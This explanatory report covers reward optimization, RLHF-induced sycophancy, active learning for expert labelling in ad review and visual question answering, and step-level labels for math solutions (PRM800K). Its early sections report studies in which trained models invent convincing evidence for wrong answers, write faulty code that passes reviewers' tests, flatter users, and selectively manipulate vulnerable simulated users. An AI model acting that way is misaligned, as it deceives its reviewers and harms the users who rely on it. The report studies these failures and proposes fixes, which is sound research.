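The distance a policy can move from its starting point grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the permitted KL divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the natural logarithm from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data justifies about 50% more divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 22%.

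These experiments define the judge's opinion as the truth. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the second, 10 reviewers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments.

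For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which was similar to how the reviewers checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
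|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

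When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the reviewers had tight time limits, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

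### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect. It compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three datasets, and the most common result was a tie. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

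Some of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. For those claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreeable replies by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured less agreeable ones by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably more like ChatGPT users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down than Community Alignment's raters are.

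Training can turn a tiny preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using the exact solution from which DPO derives its loss. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its replies, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.04 above every correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reviewers would choose the agreeing reply only 51% of the time. But with InstructGPT's drift penalty of 0.02, the best policy's odds of agreeing are exp(0.04 / 0.02) = 7.4 times the initial odds, so it agrees in 65% of its replies. Real training only approximates this policy.

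Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated more candidate replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, where the correcting replies scored higher.

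They conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people tend to favour answers that match their mistaken beliefs. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

### How much of the GPT-4o case this explains

Gao and colleagues' curves fit GPT-4o only loosely. They show a learned score rising while the judges' real approval falls, but users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the new model. The problem seems closer to the one Wen and colleagues found, in which people approve of replies that don't serve them well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* supports this reading, because the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss the problem because users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it within days.

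An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled people out in this way, but average approval would be a poor way to detect it if it had.

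How much the thumbs reward contributed can still only be inferred. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without that reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees concluded the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March model's behaviour.

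Memory may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### Reducing the influence of clicks

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides on releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. These changes should catch a sycophantic model before most users see it, but the reward that made it sycophantic could remain the same.

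Meta's researchers limited the damage by trying several weights and favouring a low one. They suggest it would be better to count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no reward.

Using AI judges instead of users can still encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to encourage it, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had an AI judge turn them into grading rules. A small model trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rules that played them down. For human data, the researchers recommend checking how often each dataset rewards agreement with false claims, and rebalancing it before training.

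Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.04 would bring agreement back down to 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement. This is difficult when a reply endorses a claim only by omission. If the detector misses such replies, training could push the model towards them.

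## Selecting cases for expert labels: ad review and visual question answering

Cursor and Meta could learn from the reactions of huge numbers of users. Users can't help check ads against a company's rules in the same way, because they don't know the rules, and the experts who do can read only a tiny share of the ads. Active learning is a way to choose which ads the experts should label so that their labels improve the agent most. Google reported a large success with it in 2025. But when Stanford researchers tried it on *visual question answering*, where an agent answers questions about pictures, it mostly did no better than choosing cases at random.

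The agents in both studies are *classifiers*, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as "clickbait" or "harmless".

### Four ways to rank unlabelled cases

Most selection rules for classifiers start from the probabilities the current model gives to the possible labels. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, names three standard rules of this kind. Here, p₁ is the probability of the most likely label and p₂ is the probability of the second most likely.

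- **Least confidence** picks the case with the largest 1 − p₁.
- **Smallest margin** picks the case with the smallest p₁ − p₂.
- **Entropy** picks the case with the largest −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all the labels.

Measuring committee disagreement requires several models. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained ten copies of a classifier, each on a different random sample of the labelled documents, and measured how far their predictions were from the average prediction. The result equals Houlsby and colleagues' score, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

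Suppose three models sort ads into "clickbait", "false claim" and "harmless". For ads A and B, all three models give the same probabilities. For ad C, two models give "clickbait" a probability of 0.98, while the third gives "false claim" 0.94. The table shows the average probabilities and the four scores, with each rule's choice in bold.

| Ad | Clickbait | False claim | Harmless | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
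|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.58** | 0.13 | **1.56** | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.51 | **0.01** | 1.16 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.98 | **0.75** |

Ad C comes first under committee disagreement and last under every other rule. The margin rule picks ad B, but labeling it may waste an expert's time. If the company blocks both clickbait and false claims, it will block ad B whichever of the two labels is right. With only two labels, least confidence, margin and entropy always produce the same ranking, because each depends only on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5.

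Some methods also select for variety, to avoid batches of near-copies. *Core-set selection* picks cases that are unlike those already labelled. It measures likeness by the distance between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each case. BADGE selects for both uncertainty and variety.

### How Google chose ads for its experts

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads selects ads for its policy experts. For a rule against clickbait, the procedure is as follows:

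1. **Make rough labels.** The developers give a language model a description of clickbait and have it label a large set of ads. The model has had no training on this task and misses many violations. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so nearly all the labels are "harmless".
2. **Group similar ads.** The developers sort the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and separately do the same with the ads labelled "harmless". If a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the model may be confusing the two.
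3. **Find the closest opposites.** Within each overlap, they look for the ads that are nearest to each other but have different labels.
4. **Ask experts.** Experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs for the budget, the developers favour those that cover a larger area of the space of ads.
5. **Divide the answers.** The developers randomly split the expert labels into a test set and a training set, and fine-tune the model on the training set.
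6. **Repeat.** The fine-tuned model labels the ads again. The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

For example, the model might label "You won't believe how fast this kettle boils" as clickbait and "See how fast this kettle boils" as harmless. The ads are close neighbours with opposite labels, so experts judge both. Like the margin rule, the procedure finds cases near the boundary between two labels, but it uses the distance between ads instead of the model's confidence. Taking pairs from many clusters makes the selected ads more varied.

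### Why accuracy misleads, and what kappa measures

Policy experts often disagree about an ad, so Krause and Chang don't treat any single label as the truth. They measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases to which two judges give the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

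Suppose experts review 1,000 ads and find 50 violations. An agent that marks every ad harmless agrees with them on 950 ads, so it is 95% accurate without catching any violations. Another agent flags 50 ads and is right about 20 of them. It misses 30 violations and wrongly flags 30 harmless ads, so its accuracy is only 94%.

Kappa ranks the two agents correctly. For the agent that never flags an ad, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the other agent, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

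### Results for two models and two tasks

Krause and Chang compared this procedure with ordinary training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They fine-tuned two of Google's small language models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion weights) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on a simpler and a harder ad-review task. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts.

| Model | Task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
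|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | simpler | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion | harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion | simpler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion | harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The simpler task took six rounds and used about 400 expert-labelled ads for training and 250 for testing. The harder task took five rounds and used about 250 ads for training and 150 for testing. The smaller model essentially did not improve, but it matched the crowd-trained version with a tiny fraction of the labels. The larger model's kappa rose by 55% to 65%. Every model stopped improving while its agreement with the experts was still well below the experts' agreement with each other.

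About 40% of the selected ads were violations, so these kappas correspond to much lower accuracy than in the example with 50 violations in 1,000. If a model also flagged 40% of the ads, a kappa of 0.36 would mean it agreed with the experts on 69% of them, and a kappa of 0.56 would mean it agreed on 79%. The experts' kappa of 0.81 would correspond to 91% agreement.

The test ads came from the same selected pairs as the training ads, so they were unusually confusing. The larger model improved on these hard cases near the boundary, but the results don't show how many violations it would catch in a day's ordinary ads.

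### How much of the saving came from selection?

The 10,000-fold reduction in the post's title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, which Krause and Chang don't describe further. In the experiments they report, the training set shrank by a factor of about 250 on the simpler task and 400 on the harder one.

The two training sets also differed in three ways. In one, Krause and Chang's procedure selected the ads, experts rather than crowd workers labelled them, and about 40% were violations rather than about 5%. Any of these differences could have improved the model.

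Label quality probably mattered a lot. On the selected ads, the kappa between crowd and expert labels was only 0.59 for the simpler task and 0.41 for the harder one. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably, though the larger model also improved on the harder task, where the experts' kappa was 0.78.

To measure the effect of selection, Google would need to train the same model on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, and Krause and Chang report no such test. A purely random sample would be a weak baseline. If 1% of ads are clickbait, 400 random ads would contain about four clickbait ads, compared with 160 in a selected set of 400 that is 40% clickbait. Experts would have to read about 16,000 random ads to find that many.

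So some kind of selection was almost certainly useful for finding violations, but a much simpler method might have worked too. For example, the developers could have randomly drawn ads that the first model labelled clickbait and ads that it labelled harmless, in proportions that gave about 40% violations. If experts had labelled those ads and a model trained on their labels had done just as well, the clusters and nearest pairs would have added nothing.

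The financial saving depends on what an expert's judgment costs. Pairs of experts rated the ads, and the test ads needed labels too:

| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads (training + testing) | 400 + 250 | 250 + 150 |
| Expert judgments, at two per ad | 1,300 | 800 |
| Crowd labels | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Break-even price of an expert judgment, in crowd labels | 77 | 125 |

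If a crowd label cost 10 cents, the crowd set would cost $10,000. The expert set would be cheaper if one expert judgment cost less than $7.70 on the simpler task or $12.50 on the harder one. A company that would pay for an expert-labelled test set anyway can leave those labels out of the comparison, which raises the limits to $12.50 and $20.

This calculation treats the resulting models as equally good, which is about right for the smaller model. For the larger one, Google might reasonably pay more for the expert labels because they produced a better model. The calculation leaves out the computing and time needed for five or six rounds. It also leaves out how much easier it is to collect a few hundred new labels than 100,000 when a policy changes or a new kind of unsafe ad appears, an advantage that Krause and Chang emphasise.

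### Questions the model could not learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, did compare active learning with random selection, and active learning performed poorly. They tested eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy, disagreement and core-set selection, with five models that answered questions about pictures by choosing from a fixed list.

Two of the four datasets were small. One had about 4,000 questions on food and the other about 5,000 on sports, each with 20 possible answers. The other two datasets, VQA-2 and GQA, had about 400,000 and 900,000 questions and well over 1,000 possible answers. All the questions already had answers, so the researchers hid the answers and revealed each one only when a method selected its question. Training began with between 5% and 50% of the questions, and each round added another 10%.

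None of the methods consistently beat random choice. On the sports questions, least confidence seemed slightly better than random with one older network, but every method did worse than random with LXMERT, the most advanced model in the study. Starting with more labelled questions helped somewhat, but not enough to beat random choice.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all of VQA-2 and recorded, for each question, the average probability the model gave to the correct answer during training and how much that probability varied. Both were low for 25% to 30% of the questions, meaning the model kept giving the correct answer a low probability however often it trained on them.

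Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 of these questions from each large dataset and found that all of them belonged to recognisable groups, which they call *collective outliers*. Some required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others needed outside knowledge, several steps of reasoning, or a guess at what the questioner meant, as with "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The labels were mostly correct, but a model that can't read text in pictures won't learn to do so from one more labelled example.

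A selection rule based on uncertainty ranks these questions near the top because the model is unsure about them. The model is still unsure after training on some of them, so the rule picks more. The methods selected easier questions only when the unlearnable ones began to run out. Random selection picked unlearnable questions roughly in proportion to their share of the dataset, which left the rest of the labeling budget for questions that could help.

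Core-set selection also failed, because it picked these questions for looking different from the ones already labelled. The disagreement rule is designed to find uncertainty that another label can remove, but it picked them too, because different versions of the model predicted different answers.

The researchers then removed the questions with the lowest combination of average probability and variation. When they removed half the pool, active learning needed a half to a third as many labels as random choice. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure. But a developer can't use this filter, because it requires labels for the whole pool.

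Google's task suited active learning better. It had two labels, and experts agreed on most of the selected ads, so most of those ads had an answer the model could try to learn. Still, the examples that helped the larger model made the 1.8-billion-weight model no better than crowd training did. Perhaps the distinctions in those ads were too fine for the smaller model, though Krause and Chang didn't test this.

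### Reusing the labels for another model

Expert labels often outlast the model they were collected for. In a 2009 passage quoted by *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), Burr Settles warned that a training set built through active learning is tied to the kind of model used to select it. A random sample doesn't have this problem.

Lowell and colleagues found that the warning was justified. On movie reviews, an LSTM, an older type of language network, reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on a random fifth of the documents. It reached 65.1% and 65.8% when two other kinds of model each chose the same number of documents, and 67.0% when it chose them itself. Selection worked better for finding names of people and places in text, where selected data nearly always matched or beat random data, even when another model had chosen it.

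Transfer seems less risky between newer models that resemble each other. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested how well three related language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, select data for one another. The selected data beat random data in 40 of 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and model pair, made no clear difference in 15 and did worse in 17. When the researchers ignored results from the early rounds, up to about 500 labels, only 5 combinations did worse.

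Over the whole run, data chosen by entropy did worse than randomly chosen data in 11 of 24 transfers, compared with 2 of 24 for BADGE. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy picks many neighbouring cases from one part of the boundary at a time, and that different models start in different parts. BADGE spreads its choices along the whole boundary from the start. A company that has only a few hundred expert labels and plans to change models soon should therefore be wary of choosing cases by uncertainty alone.

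### Later tests against random choice

Active learning has also performed poorly outside visual question answering. In *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, Ghose and Nguyen (2024) compared four active-learning methods with random choice across five datasets and seven kinds of classifier. The active methods did worse than random choice 52% of the time. With RoBERTa, the only classifier whose whole network they fine-tuned, this fell to 8%, but the average improvement over random choice was only about 1%. The old margin rule did better than most of the newer methods.

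*LLM on a Budget*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), reports a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. Instead of human reviewers, a language model sorted public comments by the type of person or organisation that had sent them, and the researchers trained smaller classifiers to reproduce its labels. A support vector machine, a simple and long-established classifier, needed 875 labels to reach 90% accuracy with active learning and 2,075 with random choice. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, needed only 10% to 20% fewer labels with active learning, an estimate based on a single run. The researchers think one reason is that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes their uncertainty a poor guide to which comments to label.

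The two studies had conflicting results for simple classifiers. In Ghose and Nguyen's tests, linear support vector machines did worse with active learning more than 60% of the time. The studies used different data, selection rules and sources of labels, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

Results for larger language models that write text have been mostly discouraging. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Flan-T5 to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. With 100 labels, active learning significantly beat random choice in only 7 of 54 set-ups, and by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Results with 500 labels were similar.

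They then trained models on 100 random sets of 100 sentences each to see what the better sets had in common. Measures of uncertainty and variety together explained only 5% to 15% of the differences in translation quality. The order of the training sentences mattered more than the choice of sentences. Models also improved most when trained on sentences they could already translate fairly well, which the selection rules tended to avoid.

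In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found a different problem with hard examples. Choosing training questions at random often worked as well as choosing them by difficulty, or better. They tested five measures of difficulty by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Some of the measures use the correct answers, so this isn't strictly active learning, but it tests the same idea that hard examples teach a model more.

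The difficult questions covered only part of the task. Pandia and colleagues sorted all the questions into clusters and compared the share of questions from each cluster in each selection with the share in the full set. Accuracy was lower when the mismatch was greater, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then sorted the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one example from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this method did about as well as random choice. On Tülu 3, a much more varied training dataset, it beat every other method when the budget was small.

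Research on choosing comparisons for preference training has also produced a negative result, as the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests.

Selecting cases seems most useful when a small random sample would leave out something important. Tülu 3 covers so many kinds of task that a small random sample can miss some, and a random sample of ads contains hardly any clickbait. When a random sample already covers the task well, selection helps much less.

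A developer usually can't tell in advance whether active learning will help. Lowell and colleagues point out that checking requires a randomly chosen labelled set for comparison, which uses up the labels that active learning was supposed to save. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology, found that uncertain savings, complicated set-up and inadequate tools still discourage people from using active learning, as they did over 15 years earlier.

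### Confident errors

Active learning can miss serious mistakes even when it beats random choice. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the model may learn to use only colour. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Least confidence, margin and entropy all put that picture near the bottom of the list for expert labelling. A committee may not help either, because all its members could learn the same shortcut from the same pictures.

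Google's method could miss such errors too. Suppose the model labels every example of a new kind of misleading ad harmless, and these ads form a cluster with no clickbait cluster nearby. They then have no close neighbours with the opposite label, so the procedure never sends them to an expert.

A developer can reduce the problem by selecting cases partly at random. Luccioli and colleagues draw cases at random and accept each one for labelling with probability 1 − p₁, so a case with 98% confidence has a 2% chance of acceptance. If the model makes the same mistake on 500 ads at that confidence, about ten will get a label. But if its confidence is 99.9%, the expected number is only 0.5.

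Lakkaraju and colleagues search for confident errors directly. Their method takes the cases the model confidently assigned to one important label, such as "harmless", and groups them by their features and the model's confidence. An expert checks one case from each group. The method then favours groups in which the expert has found errors, while still sampling groups with few checks. This works only if the errors cluster and the recorded features can distinguish them. If the errors are scattered, the search is no better than picking cases at random.

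### Random audits

In a random audit, experts check ads drawn at random from those the model passed as harmless, so the company doesn't have to guess where the errors are. If a share q of the passed ads are violations, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. So if experts check 300 ads and find no violations, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed ads are violations.

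*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves bounds of this kind for cases that an automatic filter has excluded. The proofs assume that the developer finalizes the filter before seeing the audit labels and that the labels are correct. A company that uses the audited ads to retrain its model therefore needs a fresh audit of the new model.

Random audits require experts to check more ads when violations are rare. Suppose a million ads include 5,000 violations and the model catches 3,000. The other 2,000 make up about 0.2% of the passed ads, so experts would have to check about 1,500 random ads for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 300-ad audit that cleared the 1% limit could easily find none, even though the model lets through 40% of the violations.

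Auditing cases where the model has been wrong before, in order to save money, can give a less accurate estimate than auditing cases at random. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this in a simulation with 4,000 records and about 100 audits, where the true outcomes changed but nothing visible in the records did. Choosing audits by past errors gave an estimate with a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform random choice. A method designed to guard against such changes did slightly better than random choice, at 0.056. The scenario was deliberately difficult, so it shows a risk of targeted audits rather than their usual performance.

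Targeted checks can be more efficient under other conditions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a smaller model to help select test questions, then corrected for the uneven selection when estimating a language model's performance. This reduced the error by a median of 32% compared with choosing questions at random.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared three ways of choosing cases for humans to label when researchers use those labels to check a language model's annotations: random choice, choosing low-confidence cases, and a more elaborate active method. The results differed little between them across 37 annotation tasks. How the researchers used the labels in their statistical analysis mattered much more. The study recommends randomly sampled expert labels for avoiding false discoveries.

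An audit can also lead active learning to select new kinds of cases. If experts find one of the new misleading ads in a random check and the developers train the model on it, the model may start to label some similar ads as clickbait. Some close neighbours of those ads would still be labelled harmless, so Google's procedure would begin sending such pairs to the experts.

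## Marking steps in mathematical solutions: PRM800K

Random audits find a model's confident mistakes slowly when those mistakes are rare. In mathematics, a program can find them faster by comparing the final answers of solutions that the reward model scored highly with the known answers. If a final answer is wrong, the reward model has made a confident mistake, and nobody has to read the solution to find it.

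*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, combines labels, a reward model and active learning. Reviewers labelled individual steps in solutions written by a language model. Their labels trained a reward model, which helped choose the solutions the reviewers saw next. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 school competition problems from the MATH collection.

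### Rewarding the answer or the steps

*Outcome supervision* trains a reward model only on whether each solution's final answer is right. *Process supervision* trains it on whether each step is right. Suppose a $40 kettle goes up in price by 10% and then down by 10%, and the question is what it costs now. The model writes:

1. Ten per cent of $40 is $4.
2. The price therefore rises to $44.
3. A 10% fall takes off the same $4, so the kettle costs $40 again.

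The right answer is $39.60, because the second change is 10% of $44. A process label marks step 3 as the mistake, while an outcome label marks only the whole solution as wrong, so the reward model has to learn from many such solutions which kinds of step lead to wrong answers. Outcome supervision can also reward bad reasoning, since a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. However, a program can produce outcome labels at almost no cost.

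Reviewers labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant that the step was correct and reasonable, and negative meant that it was wrong or unreasonable. Neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading or unlikely to help. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat these steps, and they counted them as positive when scoring solutions.

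Reviewers stopped at the first negative step, partly because it is hard to define "correct" after that. If the kettle solution went on to price three kettles at $120, the multiplication would be right but the price would still be wrong. Stopping there also saves work. A reviewer without the answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong, so marking that step takes little extra effort.

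### From step scores to a choice of answer

The trained reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these to get a score for the whole solution. If the three kettle steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.34.

The product of the step probabilities is the reward model's estimate of the chance that every step is right. One doubtful step is enough to lower the score. Shorter solutions also tend to score higher, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36.

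The researchers used the scores in a *best-of-N* test, in which the answering model writes N solutions to a problem and the system submits the one with the highest score.

### Showing reviewers convincing wrong answers

The researchers generated many solutions to each problem. From those with a wrong final answer, they showed reviewers the ones that the current reward model scored highest, which they called *convincing wrong-answer* solutions. The model already gave most wrong solutions low scores, so reviewing those would have been a poor use of time. Several times during data collection, the researchers retrained the reward model on the latest labels and used it to select the next solutions.

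Suppose an early reward model gave the third kettle step 0.96 instead of 0.4. The solution's score would then be 0.82, near the top of the list. A reviewer would mark step 3 as negative, and training on that label would lower the scores of similar steps. Wrong solutions with high scores also do the most damage in a best-of-N test, because a wrong solution is chosen only if it scores higher than every right one.

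Asking about low-confidence cases would favour solutions with scores near 0.5 and could miss this one, just as it misses the image classifier's error on the white dog. Selecting convincing wrong answers avoids this problem by looking for confident errors. But it requires a final answer that a program can check, which the refund agent's replies don't have.

The rule also doesn't target solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which are hard to detect with reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on PRM800K on such solutions. On average across four sets of problems, it identified the faulty step in only 38% of them. They didn't test whether OpenAI's method of selecting solutions contributed to this result.

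### Better choices from the same answering model

The main test used 500 MATH problems held back from training, with 1,860 solutions to each. Picking the solution that the process reward model scored highest gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems. Picking with an outcome reward model gave 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

The comparison between the two reward models wasn't controlled. The outcome model trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, over ten times as many solutions as the reviewers labelled, while the process model's training data came mostly from active learning. To separate these effects, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the kind of label. Process labels gave better results at every dataset size.

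The 78.2% was a record in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has since reported 97.3% on the same 500 problems with a single attempt at each.

Lightman and colleagues used the 800,000 labels to train a reward model that chooses among solutions. They had already fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, and they did not change it afterwards. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), can give a different impression because it says that process supervision "directly trains the model", which was true only of the reward model in these experiments. The answering model would have done no better with the labels than without them if it were asked for one solution. The gain appears only when a developer generates many solutions and scores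 them all.

### Where the 2.6-fold estimate comes from

Lightman and colleagues estimate that selecting convincing wrong answers made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting solutions at random. Collecting the human labels again under a different selection rule would have cost too much, so they based the estimate on an experiment in which the finished large reward model supplied the labels. If the figure also holds for human reviewers, they would have needed about 195,000 randomly selected solutions to match the 75,000 that the reviewers labelled.

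A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem to select which ones to label. Of the selected solutions, 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. The large reward model then labelled the steps, and the researchers trained new small reward models on those labels. They compared the trend in these models' results with the trend for models trained on randomly chosen solutions.

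If the small selector rates a wrong step as correct, the large model may do the same, and the label is then wrong where a correct one would be most useful. People might catch more of these steps, so the real gain could be higher or lower than 2.6. Results fell slightly below the trend with the largest selection, 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers think this happened because selecting so much of the pool left less variety to choose from.

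The researchers also tried retraining the selector as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6-fold figure therefore describes a selector trained once, whereas OpenAI retrained its reward model several times while collecting PRM800K. Using fewer labels may not save money, because the method also requires generating and scoring all the solutions that reviewers never see.

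Requesting labels for solutions the reward model is uncertain about can work here too. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one reward model several output layers, which act as an ensemble. Their system requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the layers' average probability that the step is correct lies between 5% and 95%, or the layers disagree by more than a set amount. Trained on half the labels, the reward model found errors as well as one trained on all of them, and better than one trained on a random half. This method doesn't need an answer key. But the labels again came from an AI model, so neither estimate shows how much selection reduces the number of labels needed when people do the labelling.

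### Labelling steps automatically

Soon after PRM800K, researchers found ways to label steps without reviewers. The most common is *Monte Carlo estimation*. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. If five of eight completions from step 2 of the kettle solution end in $39.60, step 2 gets a score of 5/8. If none of the eight completions from step 3 end in $39.60, step 3 is probably the first error.

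Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search to find the first error with fewer completions. They start in the middle of a flawed solution. If any completion from there reaches the correct answer, the first error is probably in the second half. Otherwise, it is probably in the first. Repeating this on a 16-step solution takes about four rounds. At eight completions per round, that is 32 completions, compared with 128 for checking every step.

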